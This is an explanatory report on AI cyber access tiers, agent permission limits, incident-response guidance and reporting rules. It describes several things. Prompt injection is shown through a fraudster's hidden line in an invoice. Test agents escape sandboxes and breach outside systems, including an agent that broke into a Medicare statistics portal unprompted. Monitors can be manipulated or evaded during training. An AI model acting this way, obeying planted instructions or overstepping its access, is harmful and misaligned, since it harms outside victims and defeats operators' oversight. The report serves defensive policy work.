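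The first step is to verify identity. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that, for Anthropic's identity checks more generally, an outside firm called Persona holds the documents and selfies. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the process with the "know your customer" checks that banks make before they open an account. Both kinds of check stop people from acting anonymously, but they don't reveal what people intend. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they also need to check nationality.

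Next the applicant explains the work, which determines the tier.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
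| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants must provide more evidence for more dangerous levels of access. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show recent work. A researcher who works alone cannot qualify, whatever their skill or record. Anthropic reviews each application for the top tier with the US government, even when the applicant is, for example, a European grid operator that wants to test its own defences.

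Approved users must also protect their accounts, since a criminal who steals one gains its privileges. Anthropic requires multi-factor login in every tier. The higher two tiers also require background checks and control of outgoing network traffic. OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory from September for individuals in Daybreak, its equivalent programme. These keys are small physical devices, so a stolen password alone won't open the account.

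After approving users, Anthropic monitors what they do. It keeps customers' data on Mythos models for 30 days by default, with exemptions for some customers, which lets it check past use when it discovers a new jailbreak. Monitoring is hard because few vetted users are attackers. If 10 of 10,000 approved users are attackers, an alarm that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 9 attackers and about 100 innocent people. Immediately suspending every flagged account would cut off roughly 11 defenders for each attacker, some of them in the middle of an emergency.

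Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Withdrawing access prevents further requests, but an attacker keeps any working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) the model has already written.

Companies can also restrict what customers do with a model, rather than who may use it. Such limits matter even more for agents. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs. A customer who can only submit code and receive a list of flaws has fewer ways to misuse the model than one who can ask for anything, but could still use a list of flaws in someone else's code to attack that software.

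### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A *staged release* starts with a small group of users and widens as the developer learns more. Anthropic began one on 7 April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies under Project Glasswing instead of putting it on sale. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyber-attacks more likely. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

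The first group had roughly 50 members. WaveSpeed, a software vendor, lists the best-known partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All the partners it names are based in the United States. Choosing these partners was a sensible way to protect many people quickly, since a repair to Windows or Linux reaches users everywhere. It did much less for a water company running specialised software that none of the 50 maintained.

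In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, lists Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan among the countries with new partners. Ten days later the export-control directive ended all access to the newer Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company then restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

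Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, two hundred was far too few, since it is at most 0.2% of that number. Individuals could not apply for Mythos until October, six months after the first companies got it.

Defenders given access to the model found many flaws, with Glasswing partners finding more than 10,000 serious ones by June. Some members of the limited programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). At Booz Allen, an American contractor, one analyst used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job the company says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

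As unwire.hk points out, the participants reported the 129,000 figure themselves, and Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or how many have since been fixed. The missing number of fixes matters more, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not repaired, and Anthropic says the slow part of security is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits pay for more use of the model, which can draft repairs, but unpaid maintainers still have to find time to check those repairs.

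### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak tiers

OpenAI released Astra more widely but limited its cyber abilities by type of user. The public version has the tightest safeguards, approved Daybreak customers can use the model for common defensive tasks, and only certain partners get its most advanced cyber features, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI restricted these features because Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber security. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that ordinary customers also had to wait for a staggered launch, and that Sam Altman apologised for the frustration it caused.

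OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for advanced research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of how often models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time with its public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised Red model, did so 95.0% of the time. Blue access removes the filters around Sol, but Sol's training still makes it refuse. Blue customers therefore gain almost nothing on this kind of work, even if they have passed every identity check.

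Astra behaved in the same way. In a test of attacks on remote systems, it refused every task when used with Blue access, whereas the newer GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test must have had about 20. OpenAI chose both tests to include requests that it wants most users' models to refuse, and the results are weak evidence about routine defence. Still, a defender often needs a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and someone on the Blue tier has to get one elsewhere.

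Some security researchers say that the limits on Blue put them behind attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their complaint is partly fair, but moving everyone to Red would also give any attacker who had got past the identity checks a better tool than the open models.

Defenders with access to GPT-6 Cyber used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The work cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 for each kernel exploit. Reports differ on how many of the flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA relays a statement that the owners had patched all of them, while ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings and that other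 fixes were still in progress. ETV Bharat's account is more cautious and fits better with how long such repairs usually take.

### Why open weights end a staged release

Larch's maker can reverse every stage so far by closing an account or changing a filter, but it can't reverse publishing the weights. Even if the company released a safer Larch the next day, anyone who preferred the old one could keep using it.

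There is still a strong case for publishing model weights, because scientists who hold them can retrain a model, examine its internal calculations and repeat an experiment years later on the same version without asking its maker for permission. A hosted model can change or disappear halfway through a study. Publishing the weights would also avoid the trouble UK AISI had in getting early access to American models.

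Openness also limits the power of a few companies. Many firms can host an open model and compete on price, and a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier. For countries without a frontier developer, the June shutdown was the strongest argument for openness. A business in Paris or Delhi lost access to Fable 5 because of a letter from the US government to a company in California, but it could have kept running an open model on its own servers.

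The case for restriction starts from the fact that wrongly releasing a model can be worse than wrongly withholding it. A company that holds back a harmless model can publish the weights next month, with only a month's benefit lost, but it has no remedy if it publishes a model that turns out to help people make a biological weapon. Open release also leaves the company without a log it could use to spot a campaign of attacks. Even an unlikely harm can be a reason for restriction if it is large enough.

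Most open models add little to what criminals can already do, so the benefits of releasing them openly should outweigh the risks. The case for restriction is strong for the few models that lead the field in a dangerous skill. A developer could host such a model first and publish the weights later, after testers have tried retraining a copy for harmful purposes. Months of hosting without incident would not be enough to show that release is safe, because they only show how the model behaves with its filters on.

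### What a few months are worth

Restricting access to a model now delays the spread of its capabilities for less time than it used to. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were generally about four months behind closed ones. In July, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. If Mythos Preview had followed that pattern, an open equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. An average lag is a poor guide to any one model, particularly one that was far ahead when it appeared. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. But on the shorter estimates, an individual researcher who got Mythos in October had little or no head start left.

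The invented figures for Larch give a rough idea of what a temporary lead over open models is worth. Its filter prevented £144 million a year in expected harm to hospitals. If an equally capable open model appears after five months, the filter will have prevented £60 million by then, and the attackers it blocks will switch to the open model. That benefit is worth having, but the filter is a much weaker reason to shut out researchers in the sixth month than in the first. A developer that keeps releasing better models can renew the lead each time, so criminals are always a few months behind.

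The lead helps defenders more if they use it to make lasting repairs. Suppose vetted users find 12,000 serious flaws and maintainers can fix 1,500 a month. If the open model arrives after five months, 4,500 flaws remain, and attackers can start looking for them. If governments or companies pay to double the rate of repair, the maintainers finish in four months. Keeping the weights closed for another three months would also give them time to fix every flaw, but no single developer can stop its rivals from publishing theirs.

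Experience with Firefox provides some evidence that repairs last. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. He also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures, so a browser already checked with one generation of models may still contain many bugs that the next could find. A repair protects only those who install it, and a hospital with old equipment may not manage that in five months.

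The same five-month lead would help much less against a biological threat. Programmers can often repair a browser within days, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and five months might not be enough to finish the trials.

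## Limits on AI agents, and what to do when they fail

Account checks and filters govern the people who use Larch. When a company runs Larch as an agent, Larch also becomes a user, because it logs in to other systems and acts there. Somebody has to decide what it may open, change and send, as they would for a new employee.

A chain of bakeries might receive 2,000 invoices a month and have an AI agent called Larch process them. The agent opens each emailed invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery note, and prepares the payment. A clerk in the same job would have a login, a spending limit and a manager. The agent needs these controls even more than the clerk does. If a fraudster hides a line in an invoice telling the reader to use a new bank account, the agent may obey it. It can also repeat a mistake on hundreds of invoices before the first supplier complains.

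The fraudster in this example has no access to the bakery's payment system, but can email an agent that does. Security engineers call the agent a *confused deputy*, meaning a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its permissions on the outsider's behalf. The fraud can be hard to spot afterwards, because the log shows an ordinary payment from a trusted account.

### Six limits on an invoice agent

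| Limit | What it means | For the invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its task needs | It can read invoices and orders and draft payments, but cannot edit suppliers' bank details or open the payroll | A false invoice that matches a real order gets through |
| Agent identity | The agent has its own account, which no person or other agent shares | The log shows "invoice agent", not the clerk who set it up | The log does not show who influenced the agent |
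| Short-lived credentials | The agent's passwords or digital keys expire soon after the task | Each batch of invoices gets a key that works for 15 minutes | A thief can still use the key within those 15 minutes |
| Network allowlist | The agent can contact only the addresses on a list | The list contains the mail server and the accounting system | The agent sends private data to the wrong person by email |
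| Isolated test environment | The agent practises in a copy of its workplace with no route to real systems | A new version handles invented invoices and a pretend bank | Somebody leaves a real connection open by mistake |
| Shutdown | Staff can stop the agent and withdraw its access | One control stops the agent, cancels its keys and holds unsent payments | Money that has already left the bank may be lost |

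The bakery also has to decide which payments a person must approve. If a clerk spends three minutes on each of the 2,000 invoices, the checks take 100 hours a month and the agent saves little. It could let the agent release small payments to familiar accounts and send the rest to a clerk. If that leaves 120 invoices, the checks take six hours.

A fraudster who knew this would send small invoices, so the company also needs a daily cap on unapproved payments. With a cap of £10,000, a fraud that staff discover on the first day costs at most £10,000. If they take 21 working days to notice, it could cost £210,000.

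An agent also makes mistakes when no fraud is involved. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises a filing in which Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 99.9%, the bakery would have about two wrong invoices a month, and at 99.999% about one every four years. A bakery can tolerate two errors a month if suppliers return the money, but a power grid operator may be unable to undo a single bad command.

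### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest official advice for a company in the bakery's position. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote it. The two American agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

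The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether the job needs an agent. The bakery might do better to ask its suppliers for invoices in a standard electronic format, which ordinary software could match to orders.

They sort the dangers into five groups, starting with privileges. In their example, which is close to the bakery's case, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

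Design and configuration errors are another group of risks. A system may check an agent's permission only at startup and keep relying on the result after someone has withdrawn the permission. Behaviour risks arise when an agent meets its goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to clear a backlog of invoices might approve doubtful ones.

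Structural risks come from linking agents, since one agent can invent a figure that another then uses as input. Accountability risks arise when several agents share a task. If a bakery using them pays the wrong supplier, its staff may be unable to work out which agent made the error or who should answer for it.

Many of the remedies are more detailed versions of the limits in the table. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. They also want organisations to keep a register of agents and refuse access to any agent not on it. No agent should be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs. People should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because an agent that makes this decision could avoid asking for approval.

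The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices and does not rank them by importance, though it does call least privilege critical. A bakery cannot adopt them all, so it would be sensible to begin with measures that limit the damage however the agent behaves, such as narrow permissions, a payment cap and logs that the agent can't alter. The agencies' view of testing supports this, since they concede that gaps left by current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

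The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against company policy, which needs care. If both agents run on Larch, the same hidden line in an invoice could mislead both. A simple rule, such as never paying an account whose details changed this week, would not have that weakness.

Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is also stricter than current practice. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Even for the bakery, drafting payments might count as low-risk, but releasing them is harder to call low-risk.

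### The October practices for training and testing

NIST, the NSA and CISA released their joint *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on 16 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The ten practices are voluntary, and the last three concern reporting. They deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits.

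The October document is new in its focus on what happens during a developer's own training runs and tests. The May guidance, which the NSA and CISA helped write, had already advised designers and deployers on reducing the risks of agents, though the National Law Review calls the October document the first government effort to do so.

Suppose Larch's developer is testing a new version on invented invoices, and the agent emails a real supplier. The practices cover what the developer should have done beforehand and what it should do next.

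**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** The first practice covers technical controls, including least privilege, a strict allowlist with a monitored gateway, and single-use machines, which the developer discards after a run so that nothing left on them can affect the next one. Developers should look especially closely at any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. They should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should not assume that a forgotten connection will stay unused, as it might for years in an ordinary office, because an agent tries many routes to its goal.

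The second practice is to prepare the organisation and its staff. They need a scale for judging severity, regular drills and a way for outsiders to report problems, so that, for example, a supplier who receives a strange email can reach somebody. A run should start only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One risk assessment may cover several runs if somebody checks that the set-up has not changed between them.

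**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** The developer writes down what each agent may do and watches for anything outside those limits by monitoring the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the machine and the network. The developer can also plant *canaries*, decoys that no legitimate task would touch, such as a false password file that sets off an alarm when opened.

The monitors need protection too. Agents should have no access to the monitoring process or its logs, and the developer should test whether the monitors raise an alarm when they should. The developer should also treat the text that a monitor reads as potentially hostile, because it could contain instructions meant to manipulate the monitor.

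Practices 5 and 6 cover the response. When the agent emails the supplier, the developer's systems should automatically stop that run and pause similar agents. Staff then revoke the credentials the agent reached, rebuild the affected environment and remove anything that could restart the activity. They also check whether similar agents were involved or got past the same control.

To find out what happened, investigators need the model version, the test environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected. The logs should include actions that the controls blocked, since ten blocked emails before a successful one would show that the agent had tried repeatedly. People should verify the key facts, and any AI system that helps should come from a different model family than the agent being investigated.

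Keeping this evidence creates security and privacy risks, because the developer has more copies of the weights to guard and logs of real work may contain personal data. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these practices with their data retention and privacy rules before an incident occurs.

**Recover (practice 7).** The developer should verify containment before restarting the agent. It rebuilds the system from versions it knows to be sound, fixes or reports the weakness, and checks that the monitors, logs, allowlist, permissions and shutdown all work. It also confirms that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it.

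Replaying the recorded actions is a better check than running the agent again. If the agent emails a real supplier in 1% of runs, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 new runs would do so, even if the developer had fixed nothing. Sending the recorded email to the gateway shows whether it is now blocked, but does not test routes the agent has not yet tried.

An incident during training needs extra care because training can reinforce whatever the agent did. If the developer penalises only the runs in which a monitor raised an alarm, it may favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Under the practices, the developer should therefore recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Finally, someone should record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

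### Which protections the summer's tests lacked

Such incidents had already happened at several developers. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cyber security evaluations and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

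The test had no enforced network limit, and describing a simulation in the instructions does not disconnect a machine from the internet. It would have helped to add a simple check before the first run that has the test machine try to open an outside website and blocks the run if the page loads.

A reviewer who read a random 1% of the 141,000 runs would have missed all three cases about 97% of the time, so a developer needs automatic monitoring of every run. The developer also cannot rely on victims to report incidents, because two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

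OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test run by Irregular, the private testing firm, in which a supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed publicly to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. A single supplier's error can therefore affect several developers. SC Media's commentator wants testing contracts to let customers find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected their runs. The records that practice 5 calls for would make that possible if the supplier keeps them for every run, not just those that look suspicious at the time.

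The July attack on Hugging Face was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI's agents got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about. A developer can't repair an unknown flaw in advance, so it needs a second barrier and a monitor that stops the run when something unexpected happens. The campaign touched accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 agent actions, which suggests that no automatic shutdown took effect early on.

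### The outside victims

The October practices mainly address developers whose agents escape. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that they neglect the organisations those agents affect. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says the true number is probably more than 80. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. The larger figure is his own tally, and his company has an interest in the subject, but his objection does not depend on the exact number.

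He points out that the practices' list of things to monitor omits the accounts, permissions and digital keys that an agent uses to act on someone else's system. An outside company can log these without relying on the agent's developer. Practice 6 also has the developer revoke only the credentials it controls, which leaves the victim to find and cancel the rest.

A victim may have little evidence left by the time it is notified of a breach. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach after 84 days, and the article describes 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. An organisation that kept logs for 90 days would have had six days left after the notice to save its records from the day of the breach.

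The charge of neglect is only partly fair. Practice 8 has developers notify the parties they harmed, and according to ExecutiveGov, the document refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, the digital keys in question. But neither the October practices nor the May guidance contains a plan for bystanders like the bakery, which could be a victim without ever having bought an agent.

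SANS, a cyber security training organisation, suggests that such companies ask whether their response plan covers whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems. For the bakery, this might mean keeping its logs for longer, listing a security contact where a developer can find it, and making sure a member of staff knows how to cancel every outside connection to its accounts.

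### NIST's planned revision

In March 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of an incident did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In November NIST set out its next steps in Internal Report 8621, which summarises a workshop held on 14 May with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will update Special Publication 800-61, its core guidance on responding to cyber security incidents.

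According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that the usual procedure of isolating a machine may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. If the bakery unplugs the computer that runs its invoice agent, the agent's keys to the mailbox and the accounting system may still work. The report therefore identifies revoking credentials and containing agents based on their permissions as areas that need more attention.

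NIST also plans to examine logging and evidence sharing, and to set up a community where organisations can compare experiences. The road map has no deadlines. NIST published the previous edition of the guidance in August 2012 and did not replace it until Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025).

The update may have two parts. Part A would deal with cyber security incidents that involve AI systems, such as a fraudster hiding a line in an invoice. Part B, which NIST has so far described only as a possibility, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. If the bakery's agent simply misreads a bill and pays it twice, the error would belong in Part B because there was no attack or security breach.

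## Incident reporting: what counts, who is told and how soon

If the bakery's agent pays a bill twice, the bakery will ask for its money back and probably tell nobody else. If the agent breaks into the supplier's accounts to check the bill, the supplier will want to know the same day, and a government may too. Reporting rules distinguish these events mainly through definitions, and the definitions in use do not fully match.

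### Definitions that overlap

In the broadest sense, an *incident* is an event in which harm or a breach of limits occurred, and a *near-miss* is one in which either nearly did. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that somebody could exploit, even if nobody has. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability.

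A *cybersecurity incident* is an attack on a system or its information. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gave NIST's workshop a working definition of such an incident for AI as an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, connected systems or the information they hold. It puts misuse and malfunction in a separate category, as NIST's possible Part B would.

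The October practices added the *SI control incident*, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's written or implied limits. A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The National Law Review explains that a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident originates from an AI system. An agent that hacks a stranger's server therefore causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a robot arm without permission may cause only a control incident.

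The word "imminently" in the working definition creates another overlap. Most people would call an attack that engineers stop at the last moment a near-miss, but it can already count as a cybersecurity incident under that definition.

### What "uninstructed" leaves out

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If the bakery's agent obeys an instruction that a fraudster hid in an invoice, the action was instructed, so it is not a control incident. Misbehaviour caused by a backdoor that someone planted in the model is not a control incident either.

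The exclusion makes sense because the two causes need different fixes. The bakery needs to screen its invoices and narrow the agent's permissions if an outsider steered the agent, but if the agent invented the payment by itself, Larch's developer needs to look at how it trained the model. A count that mixed the two would not reliably show how often agents exceed their instructions unprompted.

However, the exclusion narrows the guidance. In TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga lists the exclusion among the document's blind spots, because a company whose agent has been hijacked has still suffered an intrusion. That intrusion is a cybersecurity incident, and existing reporting laws may cover it.

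In practice, nobody may know the cause at first. When the bakery finds a strange payment, it can see the amount and the account straight away, but it may take a week to find the hidden line among 2,000 invoices. The cause can also be mixed. The hidden line might ask for a payment, and the agent might then forge a delivery note, which the fraudster never asked for, to get the payment past a check. A company that had to settle such questions before reporting would miss any short deadline, so it makes more sense to report the effect first and classify the event later.

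### Four cases

| Case | Cybersecurity incident | SI control incident | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | Yes, for the agency that runs the portal | Yes | Yes, in the portal |
| A malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes, in the agent |
| A gateway blocks an agent's attempt to reach an outside system | Possibly, if the danger was imminent | Usually a near-miss at most | Only if the attempt exposed a weakness |
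| A researcher finds a way past a safeguard and harms nobody | No | No | Yes |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The implied limits in the American definition matter here because nobody had told the agent to break in, and a human researcher given the same task would know not to.

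The malicious web page is the same kind of case as the invoice fraud. The blocked attempt is harder to classify. If Larch tries 40 forbidden addresses and a reliable gateway blocks them all, the control has worked, and there was arguably never much risk. If an engineer only switched the gateway on that morning, the same 40 blocked attempts are a near-miss. If Larch escaped from its sealed machine before the gateway stopped it, it compromised one of the operator's controls, which is arguably a full control incident even though it affected nobody outside.

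The researcher's discovery belongs in *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and the two agree on a repair before publication. CISA and four allied agencies published a guide to this in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the agencies want suppliers to publish a contact address, keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, and acknowledge them, ideally within two or three business days. CISA had learned the need for this from its own experience. A researcher who found its digital keys in a public code store sent nine emails without an answer, and the agency found out in May when a journalist called.

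A vulnerability may already have led to an incident. If the developer searches its logs and finds that somebody used the researcher's trick last month to get help with an attack, it has both a vulnerability and an incident to report.

### A report from start to finish

Suppose Larch's developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an agent in a training run read files on a clinic's server over the weekend. The *trigger* is whatever obliges or prompts the developer to report. An engineer can check a trigger such as "an agent entered a system that its operator had not authorised" in the logs that morning. A trigger such as "serious harm" would depend on the judgement of the developer, which has the most to lose.

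If the developer discovers the incident on Monday morning, a 24-hour limit would make the report due on Tuesday morning, and a 72-hour limit would make it due on Thursday morning. A 15-day limit would give the developer two weeks longer than the 24-hour limit.

The clinic should be told first, because it can change its passwords and look for other damage. Under Practice 8 of the American guidance, developers notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including the owners of systems it only passed through on the way to another target. Practice 9 covers reports to governments. Developers first meet their legal duties, which may include reporting to CISA and the police, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about the control incident or near-miss.

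The first notice needs to say little more than which system the agent entered, when and how it did so, what it read or changed, and whom to call. The clinic's technicians will later want the timeline and transcripts, which practice 8 also recommends sharing. CAISSI instead needs a description of the unsanctioned action and the best explanation for it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms. They also pointed out that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to repeat an incident, which makes the original records more valuable than for ordinary software.

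*Confidentiality* matters because attackers could use a report on an unrepaired flaw to exploit it, and the transcripts may contain the clinic's patient data. The developer will also worry about lawsuits. The National Law Review notes that the American practices do not address legal privilege, and suggests that companies conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is prudent, but legal review of every message to the clinic could delay Tuesday's notice until Friday.

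*Follow-up* means a fuller report once the facts are clearer, and action by the recipient. The Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. It describes reporting as a one-way notice from industry to an authority, unlike the continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Developers may be less willing to share early suspicions if doing so can trigger a legal deadline, and the Forum advises against rules that unintentionally have this effect.

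Finally, *publication* lets organisations that nobody thought to notify check their own systems. According to The Vanguard USA, Practice 10 recommends telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. An agency needs time to repair its portal, but an open-ended veto would also let it postpone embarrassment. A fixed publication date after the repair would better serve both the agency and the organisations that need to check their systems.

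### The rules side by side

The European and US state reporting deadlines below come from legal texts and official summaries from 2024 and 2025. The EU and New York have since amended their AI laws, so anyone who has to meet a deadline should read the version in force.

| Rule | Trigger | Time limit and starting point | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Law |
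| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident in which the signatory's model was involved | From awareness of the model's involvement: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Law |
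| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a large developer's frontier model | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | The state | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| US practices 8 to 10 | A control incident or near-miss | No fixed limit | Affected parties, CAISSI, the NSA and the public | Voluntary |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, general duty | A breach that harms a regulated network or is capable of doing so | Notice within 24 hours of awareness, full report within 72 | The regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Bill |
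| UK bill, planned AI measures | Serious AI incidents and near-misses | Not yet fixed | Not yet fixed | Planned |

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the European code and the state laws do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A developer might therefore have to answer three differently worded questions about the same incident. The larger problem is that an incident can fail to qualify for reporting under any of these rules. SB 53's definition mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that read files on a statistics portal probably meets none of these conditions. The European five-day limit seems more likely to apply, but a company could argue that the breach was not serious, and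 the portal was in Australia.

Britain's bill would extend existing rules on essential services to more data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers. Current law requires a report only when an incident has had an adverse effect. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament* explains that the bill would add breaches "capable of" having one, so some near-misses would have to be reported. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), data centres and digital service providers might also have to inform affected customers promptly.

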